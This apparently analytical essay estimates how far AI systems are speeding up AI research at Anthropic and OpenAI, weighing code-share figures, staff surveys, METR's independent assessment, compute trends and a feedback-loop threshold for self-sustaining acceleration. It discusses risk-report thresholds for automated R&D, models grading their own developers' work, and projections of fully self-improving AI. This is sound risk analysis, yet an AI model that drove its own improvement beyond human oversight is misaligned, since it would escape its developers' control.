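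### Code, agents and experiments

Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, its Claude models wrote only a few per cent of the company's code. By May 2026 they wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

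*Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026) reports newer figures from a securities filing, including that Anthropic's engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic also estimates that the share of its research and development that Claude leads under human supervision rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

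OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar change. By mid-August, the company's research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's code written by Claude | A few per cent (before February 2025) | Over 90% (September 2026) |
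| Code per Anthropic engineer, compared with 2024 | 8 times (second quarter of 2026) | Over 45 times (third quarter) |
| Share of Anthropic's R&D led by Claude | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August) |
| Agent-workdays per human workday at OpenAI | Under 1 (before June 2026) | 3.1 (mid-August) |

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, summed across agents working in parallel and any helpers they start. It does not measure how much the agents achieve. A failed eight-hour attempt counts as a full day, and a week's work finished in an hour counts as an eighth of a day.

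OpenAI also found that each active experimenter ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any month since its records began in January 2025. But its compute supply had also grown a lot, and the count doesn't show how large the experiments were. People still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Even if AI did 26% of research tasks with unlimited output, and people did the rest unaided, research effort could rise at most 1.8-fold under the weak-link formula with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5. In practice, AI also helps with the tasks that people lead, so the total gain could be larger.

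### What is 45 times as much code worth?

Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, because researchers also spend time reading, planning experiments and interpreting results. In a July 2026 note, Kwa estimates how much more a researcher achieves overall:

researcher output = (increase in code)^(share of time once spent coding)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, an eightfold increase in code raises their output 2.8-fold. This assumes AI helps only with coding. If it also made the rest of their work 1.3 times as fast, their output would rise 3.2-fold.

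The formula assumes a σ of 1 between coding and other work. Kwa found that other values barely change the result for an eightfold increase, but this is a coincidence of that particular number. Repeating the calculation for the newer figure gives a much wider range:

| Increase in code | Researcher output at σ = 0.5 | At σ = 1 | At σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | 2.7 times | 2.8 times | 2.9 times |
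| 45-fold | 3.7 times | 6.7 times | 12 times |

Engineers would have to write about 550 times as much code per hour if σ = 0.5, or spend 96% of their time coding if σ = 2. Neither is believable. Much of the extra code probably has little value, or the two figures count different things. For example, Anthropic notes that its 80% share leaves out scripts and experimental code, which its leaders include when they estimate 90% or more.

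Kwa suggests several reasons why even the eightfold increase may overstate progress. AI may use more lines for the same function. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code on tasks where they could use AI. If Claude's code is 1.8 times as long as a person's, and AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, researcher output has only about doubled. People also write programs they would never have written by hand, such as an interactive diagram of a project's tasks. Some may spend more time coding because it has become more fun. Kwa's central estimate, after considering these problems, is about 2.5-fold.

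### Faster work and more valuable work

Self-reported productivity gains have the same problem. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. A researcher might build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project.

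Even the lower figures may be too high. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. METR's staff, who know this result well, reported the smallest gains of any group in the 2026 survey. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of tenfold or more. It could see the finished work of only two, and concluded that both had overstated its value.

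Today's models are much better than those in the 2025 trial, so its result no longer applies. METR tried to repeat the experiment, which randomly assigned whether developers could use AI on each task, but it became unreliable. METR (2026) explained in February that more and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If those who benefit most stay away, the measured gain is too low. Developers who ran several agents at once also could not accurately report how long each task had taken.

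This leaves surveys as the main evidence on individual productivity inside AI companies. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research staff to compare their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude extras such as unneeded dashboards. Anthropic still thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller.

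Earlier surveys at Anthropic had fewer than 20 respondents, so a single answer could affect the results. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR recommended larger samples and more detailed answer options.

### Ratings by the companies' own models

AI companies increasingly use AI to measure how useful their AI is. Claude models produced the ratings behind the 26% figure, and a Claude model also assesses whether coding sessions at Anthropic succeeded. By that measure, the success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. OpenAI uses an AI classifier in a similar way. AI can rate far more work than people can, but it may miss the same errors as the model it is rating, or give higher scores to answers that resemble its own.

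The choice of tasks can affect a result just as much. Anthropic selected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had pursued an unhelpful direction. It asked models what they would have done instead, and a Claude judge that could see how the session ended compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. The judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion in 64% of cases, and that of the best model of November 2025 in 51%. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If one decision in ten were a mistake and the rest were good, the judge would prefer the AI's suggestion about a quarter of the time overall.

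Tasks with a fixed goal show much larger gains. Anthropic regularly asks new models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The starting program leaves a lot of room for improvement, but engineers have already optimised the programs that train the largest models.

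Company figures can also miss some of the help AI provides. At OpenAI, researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main technical support channels, apparently because agents answer them. This saves time for the people who used to reply, but a count of code or experiments would not show where the saving came from.

### Has research at Anthropic become twice as fast?

In April 2026, Anthropic said that AI was "well short of" doubling the company's overall pace of progress. Its staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, but the two claims are compatible because progress also depends on compute, and estimates of how much faster researchers must become to double the pace of progress vary widely.

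By August the company was less certain. Its public risk report said AI had made research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR read the private version and calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

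METR published its own estimate in November. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test results, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

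| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the main estimate, AI alone would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is still consistent with Anthropic's public statement in August. By Redwood Research's formula, researchers would have to work almost four times as fast to produce that speedup, which is close to what Anthropic's staff reported in March.

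The 80% figure is the weakest of these numbers. METR calls it substantially uncertain, and readers cannot check the reasoning behind it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR also says that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations.

AI also helps mainly by assisting human researchers. Globaia summarises METR's finding that AI on its own cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers see "signs of life".

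### An acceleration that began before the agents

Progress in AI has sped up before without much help from AI itself. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. METR's time horizon began to grow 40% faster that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the first reasoning models and with more use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. So an acceleration alone is not evidence of a feedback loop.

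METR's comparison period starts just before the first of these changes, so the doubling it reports comes on top of most of the 2024 speed-up. In an August 2025 study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, forecasters thought an even larger acceleration was unlikely. The median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. If METR is right, one company is now a little under halfway to that pace.

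Time horizons are less useful for studying the latest change, because the measure became unreliable just as some observers began to suspect a new acceleration. Anthropic reports that time horizons used to double every seven months and now double about every four. Its examples are Claude Opus 3, which managed four-minute tasks in March 2024; Claude Sonnet 3.7, which managed tasks of about an hour and a half a year later; and Claude Opus 4.6, which managed 12-hour tasks a year after that. The time horizon grew 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second, so these three models alone do not show an acceleration. For Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the time horizon was at least 16 hours, because it had too few longer tasks.

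Those suspicions began with Mythos Preview, which scored unusually well in spring 2026. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gave the cautious answer that it was too early to tell. Mythos Preview was a single model, and an unusually large increase in training compute could explain its results.

### Could compute explain the change?

Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and that better algorithms have had the same effect as a further threefold increase each year. Together, these make effective compute grow about 13-fold a year. The index rises by a fixed amount with each doubling of effective compute. By a rough calculation, effective compute would have to grow about 140-fold a year for the index to rise 1.9 times as fast. If algorithms kept improving at their usual rate, training compute would have to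 grow almost 50-fold a year.

No company could sustain that, but it could train one model with ten times as much compute as the trend predicts. That would raise the index by as much as a year at the faster pace adds over a year at the old one. Todd's explanation was therefore reasonable for Mythos Preview, but testing it required later models and data on their compute, both of which METR had. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR also thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

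Even if training runs grew no faster than before, researchers may have found more improvements because they had more chips for experiments. At OpenAI, a shortage of chips seems to have limited how many useful experiments researchers could run. In August 2026, the company restricted where staff could run its Astra model after early signs that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. Compute for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in one week, and researchers used about 85% of the freed compute for other work.

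### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

An acceleration is self-sustaining if it needs no growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe AI research as a chain in which better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models increase research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of its links:

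strength = (returns to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability)

Progress accelerates on its own if the strength is above 1. The first factor is the *r* of earlier sections. The calibration sets it at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year. The third factor is about 6.5 when capability is measured on the Epoch index, where each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount.

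The second factor has to be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which is where their threshold of 15% more research effort for each point on the index comes from. In other words, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency has to improve the models enough to double research effort.

Nobody has measured this factor directly. The 9% estimate assumes that AI gave engineers no clear benefit in February 2025, when Claude Code came out, and a fourfold gain by 2026. Anthropic's models rose by 16 points over this period, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8, so the gain per point is about 9% (the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09). However, the fourfold gain comes from a survey about Mythos Preview, while the 16-point rise uses the score of Claude Opus 4.8.

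It is also generous to AI, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, because it treats all research as if it consisted of engineers' work. Using Kwa's lower estimate, or allowing for compute with Redwood Research's formula, reduces the result:

| Gain over the 16 points | Increase in research effort per point |
|---|---|
| Researchers four times as productive, compute ignored | 9% |
| Researchers 2.5 times as productive, compute ignored | 6% |
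| Researchers four times as productive, compute included | 5% |
| Researchers 2.5 times as productive, compute included | 3% |

The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. The paper lists several estimates but uses only one of them. If research input triples every year, the others would change the threshold as follows:

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Necessary increase in research effort per point |
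|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pre-training, small models) | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (pre-training, largest models) | 18% |
| 3-fold (the paper's choice) | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all methods) | 13% |
| 10-fold (all methods, a 2026 estimate) | 7% |

With the last estimate, even the paper's 9% would be enough. But research input may have grown faster than assumed. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If algorithmic progress did not speed up to match, the returns to research are lower than estimated and the threshold is higher.

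### How close are current systems?

Together, these estimates put the loop's average strength since early 2025 below the threshold. If algorithms improve threefold a year, that average is between a fifth and three fifths of the strength needed. The loop may have strengthened recently, since AI helped researchers much more in 2026 than in 2025.

Anthropic's code figures give a rough idea of the trend. Output per person rose from 2.5 times its earlier level in the last quarter of 2025 to eight times that level in the second quarter of 2026. By Kwa's formula, each researcher achieved about 1.8 times as much as half a year earlier. This would meet the 15% threshold only if the models had gained fewer than four points over that half-year. But they had gained an average of at least five or six points per half-year since early 2025, so the loop was probably still too weak, even before allowing for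 compute.

The jump to 45 times as much code could reverse this conclusion. Taken at face value, it means researchers became 2.4 times as productive in a single quarter, which would be above the threshold unless the models gained about six points in that quarter. Allowing for compute lowers the six points to about three. But the 45-fold figure is the one most likely to include code of little value, so it is weak evidence that the loop has crossed the threshold.

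METR's finding that progress has doubled doesn't show this either. A loop that is too weak to accelerate progress on its own still amplifies the growth that comes from outside:

long-run pace = pace from outside inputs ÷ (1 − strength of the loop)

At a strength of 0.5, the loop eventually doubles the pace of progress, which then stays constant as long as the company keeps adding people and chips at the same rate. At 0.9, it would make progress ten times as fast. A loop can therefore speed up progress greatly well before it is strong enough to sustain itself.

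Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR's assessment as a sign that, on a naive extrapolation, fully self-improving AI may be less than a year away. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which supports this view. But the extrapolation holds only if the feedback loop keeps getting stronger, and METR has measured only one change of pace, mostly on tasks with clear answers.

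Cunningham and colleagues warn that a loop could be strong for such tasks and weak for others. AI might rapidly improve whatever a test can score, including the programs that train AI, but contribute little to harder problems such as learning efficiently in a new environment. Index scores would then accelerate much more than the models' general usefulness. A loop could also stall after a while if AI improved only some of the algorithms a model depends on. Two of these researchers write in a separate note for METR that the evidence for any one of these limits is not overwhelming, and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

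Much of the uncertainty comes from facts that AI companies already know or could find out. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish:

- the compute used to train each model since 2024, which would show how fast algorithms are improving and so where the threshold lies
- how research spending divides between staff, experiments, data and the running of AI agents, since no public figures exist for the last of these
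- the share of technical advances that AI systems produced
- results from trials that measure how much more researchers achieve with a more capable model.

The last request is the most direct way to measure the missing factor. A company could randomly assign its newest model to one group of researchers and the previous model to another, then compare what they achieve. METR's experiment ended because too few developers were willing to work without AI. This trial would avoid that problem because both groups would have AI.
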